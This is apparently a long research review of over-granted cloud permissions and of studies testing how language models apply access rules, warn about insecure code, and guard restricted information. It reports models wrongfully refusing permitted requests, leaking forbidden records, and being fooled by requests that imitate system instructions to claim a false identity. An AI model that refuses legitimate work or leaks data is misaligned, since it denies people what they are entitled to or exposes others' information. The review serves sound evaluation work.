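The study covers 13 interviewees and no companies, so it can't establish how common any of this is. It does show that the problem can arise even when everyone is competent, because some people have the knowledge and others have the authority to change settings.

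A cloud provider can also be an implementer. AWS, for example, writes policies that customers can use instead of writing their own. In December 2021, it accidentally added permission to read stored files to a policy for its support service, according to *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026). The service was meant to see only descriptions of the files, but the change widened its access without any action by customers.

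### How much excess remains

Yeboah-Duako and Datta measured excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small programs called functions that a cloud provider runs when needed. In October 2025, they searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that had at least ten stars (users' endorsements) and used the popular Serverless framework. Developers who use it with AWS can write a function's permissions in the same project as its code, so the two are easy to compare. The researchers removed projects without such permissions and projects they couldn't analyze, which left 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

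The tool PrivLess reads the source code without running it, finds each call to an AWS service, and looks up which permission the call requires. The excess is the set of permissions a function has but does not require. PrivLess is deliberately lenient and counts some permissions as required even if it found no call that uses them, as long as they fit what the function otherwise does.

By this measure, 376 of the 789 applications (47.7%) had more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

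The paper gives more prominence to another figure, that developers could remove 99.65% of the permissions they had granted, because the applications required only 1,896 of the 538,390. But about 98% of the granted permissions come from the 184 applications with a wildcard in their list of actions, which can stand for hundreds or thousands of permissions. These applications also make the averages unreliable, so the medians better reflect ordinary practice. The paper gives two different averages, 683 permissions per application in the results and 419 in the introduction.

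The 47.7% may well be too low. About 75 of the applications with a wildcard in their actions count as having no excess, although a program rarely needs everything that an AWS service can do. The tool's leniency may explain some of these cases. The measure also seems to count actions and ignore resources, so a function that needs to read one file but is allowed to read every file in the account could count as having no excess. In 354 applications, at least one permission applied to every resource in the account.

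PrivLess also makes one error in the other direction. It misses calls that pass through certain outside libraries, which makes a necessary permission look unnecessary. The researchers tried to deploy five applications with both the original and the reduced permissions. On AWS, 16 functions worked with the original permissions, and 15 of those still worked with the reduced ones. In a local imitation of AWS, the numbers were 24 and 23. The researchers attribute one of the two failures to a missed call and the other to randomness in the application itself. This small check suggests that most of the permissions identified as excess were in fact unnecessary.

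Some excess permissions are especially dangerous because they let a program obtain more permissions. According to the paper, 93 applications had permissions of this kind and only 19 needed them. The paper reports the 93 as 18.8% of applications, but 93 out of 789 is 11.8%.

The study's examples suggest that developers grant extra permissions for reasons besides fixing errors, though it doesn't record what those reasons were. In 699 of the applications, every function shared a single set of permissions. In one task manager, each of the five functions needed one permission but received six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them. Another application had permission to use an image-recognition service that its code never called. A third gave its functions 570 permissions, 517 of them for a tool that installs new versions of software. These developers seem to have granted whatever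 the application might need, or to have left permissions in place after a plan changed.

Public code is also an imperfect guide to what companies run. Some of these projects are probably demonstrations or templates, written by people who had little to protect. But other developers copy templates, including their permissions.

### Industry figures and the Capital One breach

Broad claims about cloud security often rest on much weaker evidence. Yeboah-Duako and Datta write that about 82% of enterprises have had security problems because of misconfigured policies, and that total losses exceed $5 trillion. For the first figure they cite a trade magazine and the blog of DuploCloud, which sells cloud software. According to the magazine article's title, misconfigurations cause 80% of security exposures, which doesn't tell us how many enterprises were affected. The second figure comes from a 2020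 report by DivvyCloud, a company that sold tools for finding misconfigurations.

"Misconfiguration" is also a much broader term than over-granting. *Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022) uses it for a leak of 154 million American voters' details from a database that had no password. That leak could happen without anyone granting a permission. None of these percentages would help anyone judge a model's advice about a permission change.

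The 2019 breach at the American bank Capital One is closer to the subject. Shen lists it as a misconfiguration that leaked 140,000 Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Yeboah-Duako and Datta, relying on a 2022 academic analysis, write that permissions with a wildcard for resources exposed more than 700 storage buckets. If that is right, an intruder who gained control of one program could read far more than that program's own data. But both accounts are second-hand, and neither reproduces the bank's policy or explains how the permissions came to be so broad. An administrator may have widened them to stop an error, or they may have been that broad from the start.

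## Whether models warn that their advice or code grants too much

Suppose a developer asks a language model, "My reporting script gets 'access denied' when it reads sales/november.csv from our storage bucket. How do I fix it?" The script runs under a role named "reports", and the bucket holds 5,000 files, 60 of them in the sales folder. The model could answer in several ways:

| Answer | What the model recommends | Who gains access |
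|---|---|---|
| Over-granting | Let everyone perform every S3 action on the bucket | Anyone on the internet, unless a public-access block stops them |
| Minimal | Let the reports role read files in the sales folder | Everything that uses the reports role |
| Asking | Find out what else uses the role and whether someone closed the folder on purpose, then apply the minimal rule | Only the programs that the developer has considered |

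The over-granting answer resembles a common workaround that Hall and colleagues describe, in which administrators allow every S3 action so that nothing fails and plan to narrow the permissions later. Once the error is gone, nothing reminds them to do so.

The minimal answer is much better, but it can still grant too much. The model may make the file pattern slightly too broad, which is the semantic drift that Vatsa and colleagues describe. Even a perfectly written rule grants too much if 12 scripts share the reports role, because all 12 could then read all 60 files. That makes 720 combinations of script and file, when the developer needed at most 60. The rule looks the same however many scripts use the role, so a model that can't see which scripts use it has to ask the developer, or at least tell them what to check.

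Asking doesn't have to delay the developer. The model could give the minimal rule and add, "This also applies to anything else that uses the reports role."

### Detecting, avoiding and volunteering

The ability a model needs depends on what the developer asks. If the developer shows it the over-granting policy and asks whether it is safe, the model has to detect the problem. If the developer asks for a policy, the model has to write one that doesn't grant too much. If the developer asks only about the error, the model has to volunteer a warning, as the agent at Meta apparently needed to do.

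Most research on these abilities concerns ordinary software flaws, not permissions, but it shows that models can introduce flaws they are able to detect. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested five leading coding agents on projects that already contained vulnerable code. All five copied vulnerabilities into their new code, yet on average they identified the flaws they had introduced in 69.9% of later reviews. Warning the agents not to copy bugs did not solve the problem. In 76.5% of cases the agents said they were following the existing code, which is weak evidence because it is a model's account of its own behavior, but it is consistent with the experiment.

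The same habit of following the surrounding code would be harmful with permissions. Only 6.6% of the serverless applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied defined permissions separately for each function, so an agent with this habit would usually add its new permission to a set shared across functions.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) also reports that models can find vulnerabilities in code they have just written, and that asking for "secure code" helps only sometimes. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that most of the working solutions coding agents produced on the SusVibes benchmark were insecure, even when the request hinted at the vulnerability.

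Models also miss vulnerabilities when they review code. In *Secure Coding with AI* (2025), GPT-4o found about 56% of them. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did better a year later, although the models regularly reported flaws that didn't exist. *SecProbe* (2026) gave agents the harder task of identifying vulnerabilities and repairing them completely. The best setup, which used GLM-5.3, passed 28% of its runs. Many of the failed runs still fixed part of the problem.

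### Unrequested warnings on Stack Overflow questions

The main study of whether models volunteer warnings is *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025), which tested models from 2024 on 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Every question included vulnerable code, but none mentioned security. In one, a developer asked why extra characters appeared at the end of each web address in a file. The code also disabled the check that a website is genuine, which lets an attacker intercept the traffic. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the extra characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

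In half of the questions, Stack Overflow users had pointed out the security problem in a reply. In the other half, nobody had, and the researchers renamed variables and restructured the code so that the models couldn't rely on having seen it in training.

| Model | Warned when forum users had noted the flaw | Warned when nobody had, and the code was disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (17%) |
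| Llama 3 | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (13%) |
| Claude 3 | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on the disguised questions because they depend on familiar training data. That may be right, but flaws that forum users had noticed were probably easier to notice, and the two sets contained different mixes of flaws. The models warned about passwords and keys written directly into the code at nearly the same rate in both sets, 30% and 28.5%, though the disguised set had only seven such questions.

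When the models did warn, they explained the cause of the problem in 91% to 95% of their warnings on the undisguised questions, compared with 82% for Stack Overflow users. The study had no questions with safe code, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms, and a model that warned about everything would have scored well.

The researchers then took 50 questions on which no model had warned and gave them to GPT-4 again with two versions of the prompt. One added the phrase "Address security vulnerabilities", and the other added the findings of CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaws.

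| Questions | Warned after the general phrase | Warned after CodeQL's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Forum users had noted the flaw | 19 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Nobody had, and the code was disguised | 6 of 25 | 20 of 25 |

These results suggest two reasons why GPT-4 originally gave no warning. It found most of the flaws in the first row once the prompt told it to look, so it could detect them but didn't do so unprompted. A reminder about security can fix that problem, but not the one in the second row, where GPT-4 mostly missed the flaw even when told to look.

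CodeQL's findings helped with both, but they already contained the answer. GPT-4 only had to pass it on, and still failed to in six cases. In four of the 50 answers, it dealt with the security problem but didn't answer the user's question. For the bucket question, the equivalent of CodeQL's findings would be a list of everyone who gains access under the proposed rule, which change-impact analysis can produce but CodeQL can't.

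Sajadi and colleagues also looked at conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared publicly by October 2023. They found 102 technical conversations that discussed security, and ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them. The most common topic, with 18 conversations, was faulty authentication or authorization, which is close to access control. Most of ChatGPT's unprompted remarks were general reminders to keep security in mind. Users took up the subject in only 14 of the 69 conversations.

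Nobody appears to have repeated the Stack Overflow experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, so the low warning rates come only from older models. Current models may do much better.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory*, studied assistants that remember a user's preferences between conversations. They told each assistant to remember that the user preferred some insecure technique "for ease of debugging", then requested code in a new conversation. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen-3.5-Plus and Grok-4.2.

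The stored preferences raised the share of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the model and programming language. Warnings increased by 5.4 to 14.0 points less than vulnerabilities did. ChatGPT mentioned the stored preference in 2.3% of its answers, and Gemini in 10.3%. An administrator who once asked for an open storage bucket during testing could plausibly be given another months later, with no explanation.

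### Warnings in infrastructure as code

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, storage and permissions in files that software then applies. If a file sets a storage bucket to public, the software makes it public, so these files are a better test of access control than ordinary programs.

In *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026) come closest to measuring warnings about permissions. They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on files for Ansible and Puppet, two tools for configuring servers. They used insecure files from GitHub to derive 89 requests that tend to lead to insecure code, such as one to encrypt passwords with an outdated algorithm. They ran each request as written, then again with the word "secure" added.

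| Result | GPT-4o: as written → with "secure" | Gemini 2.0 Flash: as written → with "secure" |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, no warning | 75% → 44% | 56% → 34% |
| Insecure code with a warning | 17% → about 39% | 37% → about 58% |
| Secure code | 7% → 17% | 7% → 8% |

The approximate figures are 100% minus the other two results. If they are right, adding "secure" mostly led the models to warn about insecure code rather than stop writing it.

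The 7% is partly a product of the test, because when a user asks for an outdated algorithm by name, a model can write secure code only by overriding the request. A model can reasonably do what the user asked and explain the danger, so the warnings are more informative than the share of secure code. When the prompt didn't include the word "secure", GPT-4o warned about 18% of its insecure code and Gemini about 40%.

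One of the nine flaws in the study, "admin by default", concerns permissions directly. It means giving a program or account administrator rights as a matter of course. The researchers report how often the models detected this flaw when asked to review a file, but not how often the models warned about it. They used a short general prompt and a longer guided prompt with step-by-step instructions. The table combines results for the Stack Overflow and GitHub files and compares this flaw with another that affects who can reach a system.

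| Flaw | GPT-4o: general → guided prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash: general → guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights by default (28 files) | 16 → 10 detected | 19 → 13 detected |
| Service listening on every network address (18 files) | 14 → 17 detected | 7 → 12 detected |

The guided prompt improved detection overall but worsened it for administrator rights. The prompt also produced many false alarms. On the Ansible files from GitHub, only about one in 15 of GPT-4o's reports of excessive administrator rights was correct, and one in 18 of Gemini's.

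A likely explanation is that code opening a service to every network address usually contains the text "0.0.0.0", which a model can learn to look for, whereas administrator rights are excessive only if the task doesn't require them. Installing software often requires them, so the same line can be correct in one file and a mistake in another. Whether a permission is excessive generally depends on the task, so good results on other flaws may not carry over to permissions. The numbers are small, though, and both models are old.

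In their opening example, the researchers asked ChatGPT for an Ansible file with a built-in "superadmin" account, a weak password and a service reachable from anywhere. ChatGPT supplied it without a warning. When they asked whether the code was secure, it listed several problems but missed the default administrator account.

### Why two scanners disagree about the same files

Studies of newer models mostly use scanners, programs that check configuration files against a fixed list of rules. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) gave seven models 17 tasks that involved writing files for AWS in Terraform, a widely used infrastructure language. The prompts either left security out, gave basic security advice, or listed the scanners' rules and the settings they require.

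The table shows how many files passed the scanners Checkov and Trivy at each level of advice, for the three large commercial models. The number of files compared is for the most detailed level.

| Model | Files compared | Passed Checkov: none / basic / detailed | Passed Trivy: none / basic / detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 0 / 4 / 31 | 4 / 105 / 124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 5 / 78 / 84 |
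| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 51 / 24 |

With detailed advice, 23.1% of Claude's files passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. Files from the four smaller open models almost never passed either scanner. The Claude model was probably Opus 4.5, since the researchers requested it as "claude-opus-4-5".

The gap between the scanners is so wide partly because a file fails if it breaks a single rule, so a scanner with more relevant rules tends to fail more files. A model that satisfies each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass a scanner with two relevant rules about 90% of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90), but one with 30 relevant rules only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21).

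The scanners also have different rules. Vargas and colleagues counted only Trivy findings of medium severity or higher, while any Checkov finding made a file fail. No file passed Checkov but failed Trivy. The most common Checkov failures were for missing storage event notifications (583 findings), copies of data in another region (534) and network logs (229). These features can be useful, but leaving them out gives nobody new access.

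The tasks covered storage, encryption keys and private networks but not IAM policies, and the paper doesn't report permission findings separately, so we can learn little about over-granting from the results. A scanner can have a rule against public buckets, but it has no general rule for deciding which employees should be able to read a company's sales folder.

In the study, hardly any file passed either scanner when nobody mentioned security, as in the developer's bucket question. Giving a model specific findings helped, as it did with the Stack Overflow questions. After GPT-5.4 received the scanners' reports on its own files, the share that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but the share that passed Checkov rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%.

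### Comparing models with human-written files

These pass rates don't show whether people would have done better. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran the same three scanners on 1,196 files written by models and 634 written by people. The 12 model configurations included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main measure was the number of scanner findings per resource (such as a bucket or server) defined in the file.

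Small files tend to have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. Files from every model configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times as many findings per resource as the human files. The ratio was highest for files with one resource, at 4.9. It was around two for medium-sized files and 1.4 for files with 20 or more resources, where the difference was not statistically significant.

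The comparison has serious weaknesses, some of which Shaw describes. The human files were written for other purposes, and many were polished examples. In 52 of the 100 tasks, the request itself called for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote login. Without those tasks, every configuration was still at least 2.4 times the human level. Only 15 tasks described a function without mentioning security either way, and their ratio was 4.0. When an outside auditor sorted the tasks again, the ratio for such tasks was 2.5.

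A counting error may have inflated the gap further. The software that counted resources found an average of only 0.90 per file in the models' CloudFormation files (AWS's own format) and 1.15 in their Kubernetes files. Shaw acknowledges that it missed many resources and therefore warns against comparing formats. But the same error would also put large files in the one-resource group, where the reported gap is widest, and greatly inflate that group's findings.

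The results for Terraform files are more reliable because the counter worked best on them. The models averaged 4.60 findings per resource and people averaged 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. The models' files were much larger, so the gap would probably be wider for files of equal size. Models seem to produce more findings than people, but the figure of about 3.5 is doubtful.

Of 38,803 findings in the models' files, 2,849 (7%) concerned identity and access management. The real share could be much higher, because another 27,111 findings had no clear category. Shaw gives no figure for humans in this category, and the 38.1% over-granting rate from administrators' forums can't be used instead, because it counts whole fixes rather than findings per resource.

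The study also can't show whether models warn people. Its instructions told the models to return only a block of code, so a warning could appear only as a comment in the code.

### A direct test of warnings about access

No published study appears to measure how often models warn that their advice will give more people access. Firouzi and colleagues counted warnings and included a permission flaw in their study, but they didn't report how often models warned about that flaw. Sajadi and colleagues tested whether models warn without being asked, but they used flaws in Python and JavaScript code.

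A direct test could use three versions of questions like the one about the bucket. The error message, the question and the minimal rule would be the same in each. In the first version, the model sees a list showing that only the reporting script uses the role, so it has no reason to warn. In the second, the list includes 11 more scripts, and the model should warn. In the third, the list is missing, and the model should ask for it or tell the developer to check what uses the role. Software that compares access before and after a change could supply the correct answers.

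Pairing the questions would also prevent a model from doing well by adding the same reminder to every answer, since such a model would be right only half of the time on the two versions with a list.

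## Data classification and need-to-know

Some organizations base access on a person's current task as well as their role, and governments have written some of the most detailed rules for doing so.

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for classified government information in the United States. The order is still in force, and in March 2026 the office that oversees the classification system issued guidance under it on using AI tools with classified information (ISOO, 2026).

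Classification is a property of information. An official may label information Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies.

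Clearance is a property of a person. It is the everyday name for an agency's decision that someone is eligible to see classified information.

Need-to-know depends on the combination of a person, a piece of information and a task. The order defines it as a determination that someone requires specific information "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". The *need-to-know* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds a second definition, in which an authorized holder of the information decides whether the recipient requires it for official duties.

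Access to classified information normally requires clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and need-to-know. But agencies can waive need-to-know for historical researchers and former presidents, and they can share necessary information with uncleared people when lives are in imminent danger.

### Cases that a label doesn't settle

Suppose a logistics officer with Top Secret clearance asks an AI assistant for a Secret report about a region where the officer has no duties. The clearance is high enough, but the officer is not allowed to read the report because they have no need to know. A model that only compares the officer's clearance with the report's classification will wrongly approve the request.

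To summarize a Secret report for an uncleared reader, a model has to track which paragraph each fact came from. Executive Order 13526 requires people who paraphrase or summarize classified information to carry its markings over to the new document, so rewording a Secret paragraph doesn't make it safe to share. But the order also requires a classified document to show which of its portions are classified, and a summary that uses only the unclassified portions may itself be unclassified. A model that refuses because of the label on the cover may therefore withhold information the reader is entitled to.

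Harmless records can also become sensitive in combination. A fuel delivery, a block of hotel rooms and a change to the leave calendar might each be unclassified, yet together reveal when and where a military unit will deploy. The order allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that the individual items don't and that connection meets the usual standards for classification. Giving a summary the highest label among its sources, a cautious rule for ordinary summaries, fails here because none of the sources has a label. Checking the reader's permission for each file fails for the same reason.

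An assistant that can search thousands of files makes these combinations much easier to produce, and no label may exist for the result. Under the order, employees who produce something that seems to need classification but lack the authority to classify it must protect it and send it to an agency that has the authority, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. An assistant could do much the same by holding back the answer and referring it to a person.

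Models could also wrongly conclude that a leaked document is no longer classified. Under the order, an unauthorized disclosure doesn't automatically declassify information.

### Purpose is missing from the role table

Suppose two finance employees at the invented company are auditing different suppliers. They have the same role, so the role table lets both of them read all 2,000 contracts. Under need-to-know, each could read only the contracts of the supplier they were auditing, and only until the audit finished.

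The company could create a separate role for each audit. The role table would then record need-to-know fairly well, as long as somebody opened and closed the roles on time. The administrators whom Bauer and colleagues interviewed disliked managing exceptions, and often nobody told them when people changed jobs, so many companies would probably struggle to keep these roles up to date.

An employee who is asked why they want a file has the most interest in getting access and can easily invent a fluent explanation. An assignment record or an open support ticket is better evidence, if the model can look it up. Without such a record, the model can judge only whether the stated purpose is plausible.

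### ACCESS DENIED INC

In *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) tested what they call sensitivity awareness, the ability to give information to everyone the rules entitle to it and to no one else. They turned a public income dataset into a mock company with 45,233 employees. Employees could see their own data, supervisors could see the data of the people they supervised, and the human resources department could see everyone's.

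Each prompt included the rules, the record in question, five other employees' records and a request for a detail such as a salary or marital status. The models had to give either the requested detail or a fixed refusal sentence, so that software could grade nearly all the answers. Each model answered three sets of 3,500 questions.

The paper counts both leaks and wrongful refusals as "wrong". It then treats the "wrong" rates, 18.3% for Grok-2 and 25.6% for GPT-4o, as leak rates. This is misleading because the figures include wrongful refusals and are shares of all requests, although a model can leak only when a request is forbidden.

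The accuracy figures limit how common each error can be. Every model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on permitted and forbidden requests, so half of the requests must have been forbidden. Grok-2 failed on 4.5% of permitted requests, so wrongful refusals account for at most 2.2 points of its 18.3%. The remaining 16 points or more are leaks, so it leaked at least 32% of the forbidden information. The same calculation gives the ranges below.

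| Model | Correct on permitted requests | Correct on forbidden requests | Forbidden requests graded as leaks | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 96% | 65% | 32–35% | 2–4% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 35–42% | 9–16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 35% | 0–36% | 0–36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 24% | 74–76% | 1–2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 95% | 35% | 51–56% | 0–5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 84% | 35% | 38–54% | 0–16% |
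| Llama 3.2 3B | 48% | 10% | 48–90% | 10–52% |

The ranges are wide for models that often gave false or badly formatted answers, which the benchmark counts separately. GPT-4o mini gave such answers to 36% of requests, so its results are weak evidence of whether it understood the rules. Llama 3.3's results are clearer, because it could find the right record and copy the right detail, but it usually did so whether or not the person was allowed to see that detail.

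Some requests imitated the format of the system's own instructions to claim a false identity. No model handled more than 51% of these correctly, and the distilled DeepSeek model handled only 14%. GPT-4o also made many errors on a separate set of requests from supervisors, which the rules always allowed. It answered 59% of these correctly, compared with 84% of all permitted requests.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do far better. Fazlija and colleagues accept that a database could enforce the rules without a language model. They chose tables to make the test easy, and argue that models which fail on tables will do worse on documents that mix public and restricted passages, where filtering out whole files would remove too much. That is a reasonable argument for studying whether models can apply access rules. But the benchmark doesn't test need-to-know, because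 its rules let anyone in human resources look up anyone's marital status without needing a reason.

### Requests that explain themselves

In *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, a paper from a workshop at the language technology conference ACL 2025, Hemken, Koneru and colleagues studied requests in which people explain why they want something. They had GPT-4o-mini write emails asking for confidential information, modeled on real emails from the energy company Enron. The model also wrote a rule and the correct decision for each request. Half of the 1,864 requests were permitted. The researchers checked 300 by hand and used those as the test set.

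The table shows how often the decisions were correct. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the model saw with the request | GPT-4o-mini, no examples | GPT-4o-mini, two examples | Llama 3, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 80% | 85% | 76% |
| The right rule | 84% | 90% | 87% |
| Every rule in the dataset | 78% | 85% | 60% |
| Ten rules chosen by a search model | 77% | 71% | 64% |
| One rule chosen by a search model | 58% | 59% | 52% |

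The last row matters for real organizations, whose rulebooks may be too long to put in every prompt. Giving a model a rule about another department's files can do more harm than giving it no rule. GPT-4o-mini was right 80% of the time with no rules, but only 58% of the time when a search model picked one rule for it.

The researchers also gave 20 of the requests to 23 master's students. Students who saw the right rule chose correctly 79% of the time, and those who saw no rule 56% of the time. On the same requests, GPT-4o-mini scored 90% with the rule and 85% without it. These figures contradict the conclusion in the paper's abstract that prompted models did not surpass people.

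The model did surprisingly well without the rules, given that the students barely beat guessing. Hemken and colleagues suggest that the students knew too little about how American companies work. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the requests and decided the answers, and the wording of a request can reveal the answer. In the printed example, a marketing employee asks for the fees on a deal and adds, "While I understand that this information is restricted to specific groups". A model can learn to refuse requests that contain this kind of apologetic wording.

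The fine-tuning results make this explanation more likely. Llama 3 reached 98% accuracy after training on 1,564 more of the generated requests. The training included no rules, and the model still scored 96% when the test included none either. A version trained with the rules did worse, scoring 93% with the right rule and 87% without. Llama 3 therefore probably learned how GPT-4o-mini writes forbidden requests more than how to apply an organization's policy.

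The marketing example doesn't test need-to-know either. The employee explains at length how the figures would help with planning, but the rule limits access to finance, accounting, certain executives and compliance auditors. The correct answer therefore depends on the employee's department, not the stated purpose.

### Training permissions into a model

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* goes further, by training models on which roles may receive answers to which questions. Its two invented organizations had 20 roles each, and each role inherited the permissions of the roles below it. If S(r) is the set of questions assigned to role r, then role r may ask

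A(r) = the union of S(r′) for every role r′ at or below r.

Some models only decided whether to allow a question, while others answered or refused it directly. Each test had 500 permitted questions and 500 forbidden ones. Of the forbidden questions, 300 came from real roles that lacked permission, 100 came from roles outside the organization, and 100 had a garbled role label, such as "1..2" instead of "1.2".

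The best accuracy was 90.0% on questions adapted from an existing collection and 89.3% on questions written for the study. The models rejected nearly everyone from outside the organization but did worse when a real employee asked for something that belonged to another role. Language models that only decided whether to allow a request caught between 66% and 80% of these mismatches on average, depending on the model and dataset. Of these, the model with 89.3% accuracy wrongly refused 2% of permitted questions but let through 25% of mismatches.

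Even the overall accuracy is somewhat inflated. It matches the published error rates exactly if it covers only the permitted questions and the mismatches, which make up 800 of the 1,000 questions. The model with 89.3% accuracy also accepted more than two thirds of the garbled labels, and including all 1,000 questions would lower its accuracy to about 85%. The 90.0% figure would fall to about 87%. Garbled labels should be rare if software supplies the role, so the mismatches are the more serious weakness.

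Models that answered directly were less accurate, and the best scored 85.3%. That is a disadvantage for an assistant, which has to produce answers as well as decisions.

In a company whose permissions change every day, this approach would handle some changes but not others. Each question comes with the employee's role, so when someone moves from finance to sales, software can send the new role without retraining the model. But the model's weights store what each role may see. If the company closes the contracts folder to finance, the model will keep applying the old rule until someone retrains it, which could take up to a week if training is weekly. The paper states that it did not address roles added or changed after training.

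The administrator also cannot confirm the result of retraining. A solver can check an ordinary policy, but the model's weights contain no written rule for it to analyze, so the administrator can only test the model with sample questions. If the training data included restricted material, the model's refusals may be the only protection for that material.

Training permissions into a model is therefore not a sound way to enforce them where they change daily. It makes more sense to train a model to use permissions that software supplies with each request. Klisura and colleagues tried this with database permissions, but their models did poorly on unfamiliar databases. AdapterSwap, an earlier system discussed in the role-aware study, is a compromise that keeps a separate set of add-on weights for each access level and chooses among them when a request arrives. An administrator can remove a person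 from a level immediately, but moving a document to another level still requires training.

### Answers that hide missing evidence

If software withholds every forbidden file from a model, the model can't leak them, but its answer may still mislead the user. In an example from *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026), a model must say whether a deal involving Westbridge MedTech should go ahead. The files that the user may read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex describes an uninsured liability that would lead anyone who read it to block the deal. The system has enforced access correctly, yet the user may approve the deal because they believe the review was complete.

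The benchmark has 72 tasks, with 24 each on business deals, compliance audits and security incidents. Each task has six invented documents, one of which contains the decisive material. The user isn't allowed to read that document in 58 tasks but is in the other 14, so a model can't do well by always warning that something is missing. Some of those 58 tasks allow a partial answer with a warning, while others require the model to give no answer.

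The main measure is the share of incomplete tasks on which a model gives an answer that looks complete without correctly reporting the gap. A simple program that answered from the visible files failed every time. Tallam presents this as evidence that silent filtering is unsafe, but the program was written never to mention gaps, so it was bound to fail.

Actual language models rarely failed in this way. The test covered five models on the first two groups of tasks and three Claude models on the security incidents. The published rates work out to seven failures in 256 attempts at incomplete tasks. Claude Haiku made six of them, on 21 business deals, and GPT-4o made one. On the security incidents, Haiku made the opposite mistake by giving no answer in 21% of the cases where it could safely have answered.

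The models were worse at explaining what was missing. Their gap reports scored between 0.35 and 0.79 out of 1 for naming the restricted area, the missing evidence and the conclusions it affected. Users can't tell from a vague caveat whether to ask for wider access or pass the decision to someone who has it.

Real work may produce more failures than this test did. In the Westbridge example, one visible document mentions that restricted files exist and are not included, but a search tool that silently drops forbidden files gives the model no such hint. Fei and colleagues saw a related problem when they hid forbidden database columns from GPT-5-mini, which tended to answer from the remaining columns.

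Even a good gap report can reveal restricted information. The expected report in the Westbridge example names a missing "liability annex", so the user learns that one exists and gets a hint of its contents. US agencies may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. When a file's existence is restricted in this way, the assistant could attach the same notice to every answer, stating that the answer covers only the files the user may open. The notice would reveal nothing about restricted files, but it wouldn't help the user tell a complete answer from an incomplete one.

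### Contextual integrity

Need-to-know closely resembles contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is proper if it follows the norms of the setting. Five things describe each flow of information: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it. For example, an employee may properly tell the company nurse about a back injury in confidence. If the nurse then tells a manager who is deciding on promotions, that flow is improper even though the information is the same.

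*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) applies this to conversations in which one language model seeks another's private information. Sharing is right only if the recipient has a legitimate role and the present context calls for the information. Some test cases involve someone with a legitimate role in a different context but not in this conversation. This is very close to the case of the cleared officer with no relevant duties, which none of the role-based tests above includes.

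The best source for workplace results is *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 125 scenarios, an agent has to find material in an employee's emails, chats and meeting notes, then send a message to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. Each scenario normally has four facts that the message needs and four that the recipient shouldn't receive. The agent is allowed to read all eight, so no permission check would stop it from sending them.

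| Model | Sensitive facts disclosed | Messages that disclosed at least one | Necessary facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 21% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 11% | 28% | 93% |
| Kimi-K2 | 15% | 31% | 96% |
| Grok-3 | 27% | 51% | 95% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest leaks of the nine models, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. It may have been more careful, or it may just have written less. GPT-5 and Grok-3 are easier to compare because they included about the same share of the necessary facts, but Grok-3 disclosed more than twice as many sensitive ones. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 included more necessary facts and more sensitive ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes leave out a secret because they fail to notice it in a long transcript.

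Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of messages with a leak from 28% to 21%, but it also reduced the share of necessary facts included from 93% to 81%. Asking it to consider the sender, the recipient and each fact in turn led to a similar leak rate (22%) and kept more of the necessary facts (85%).

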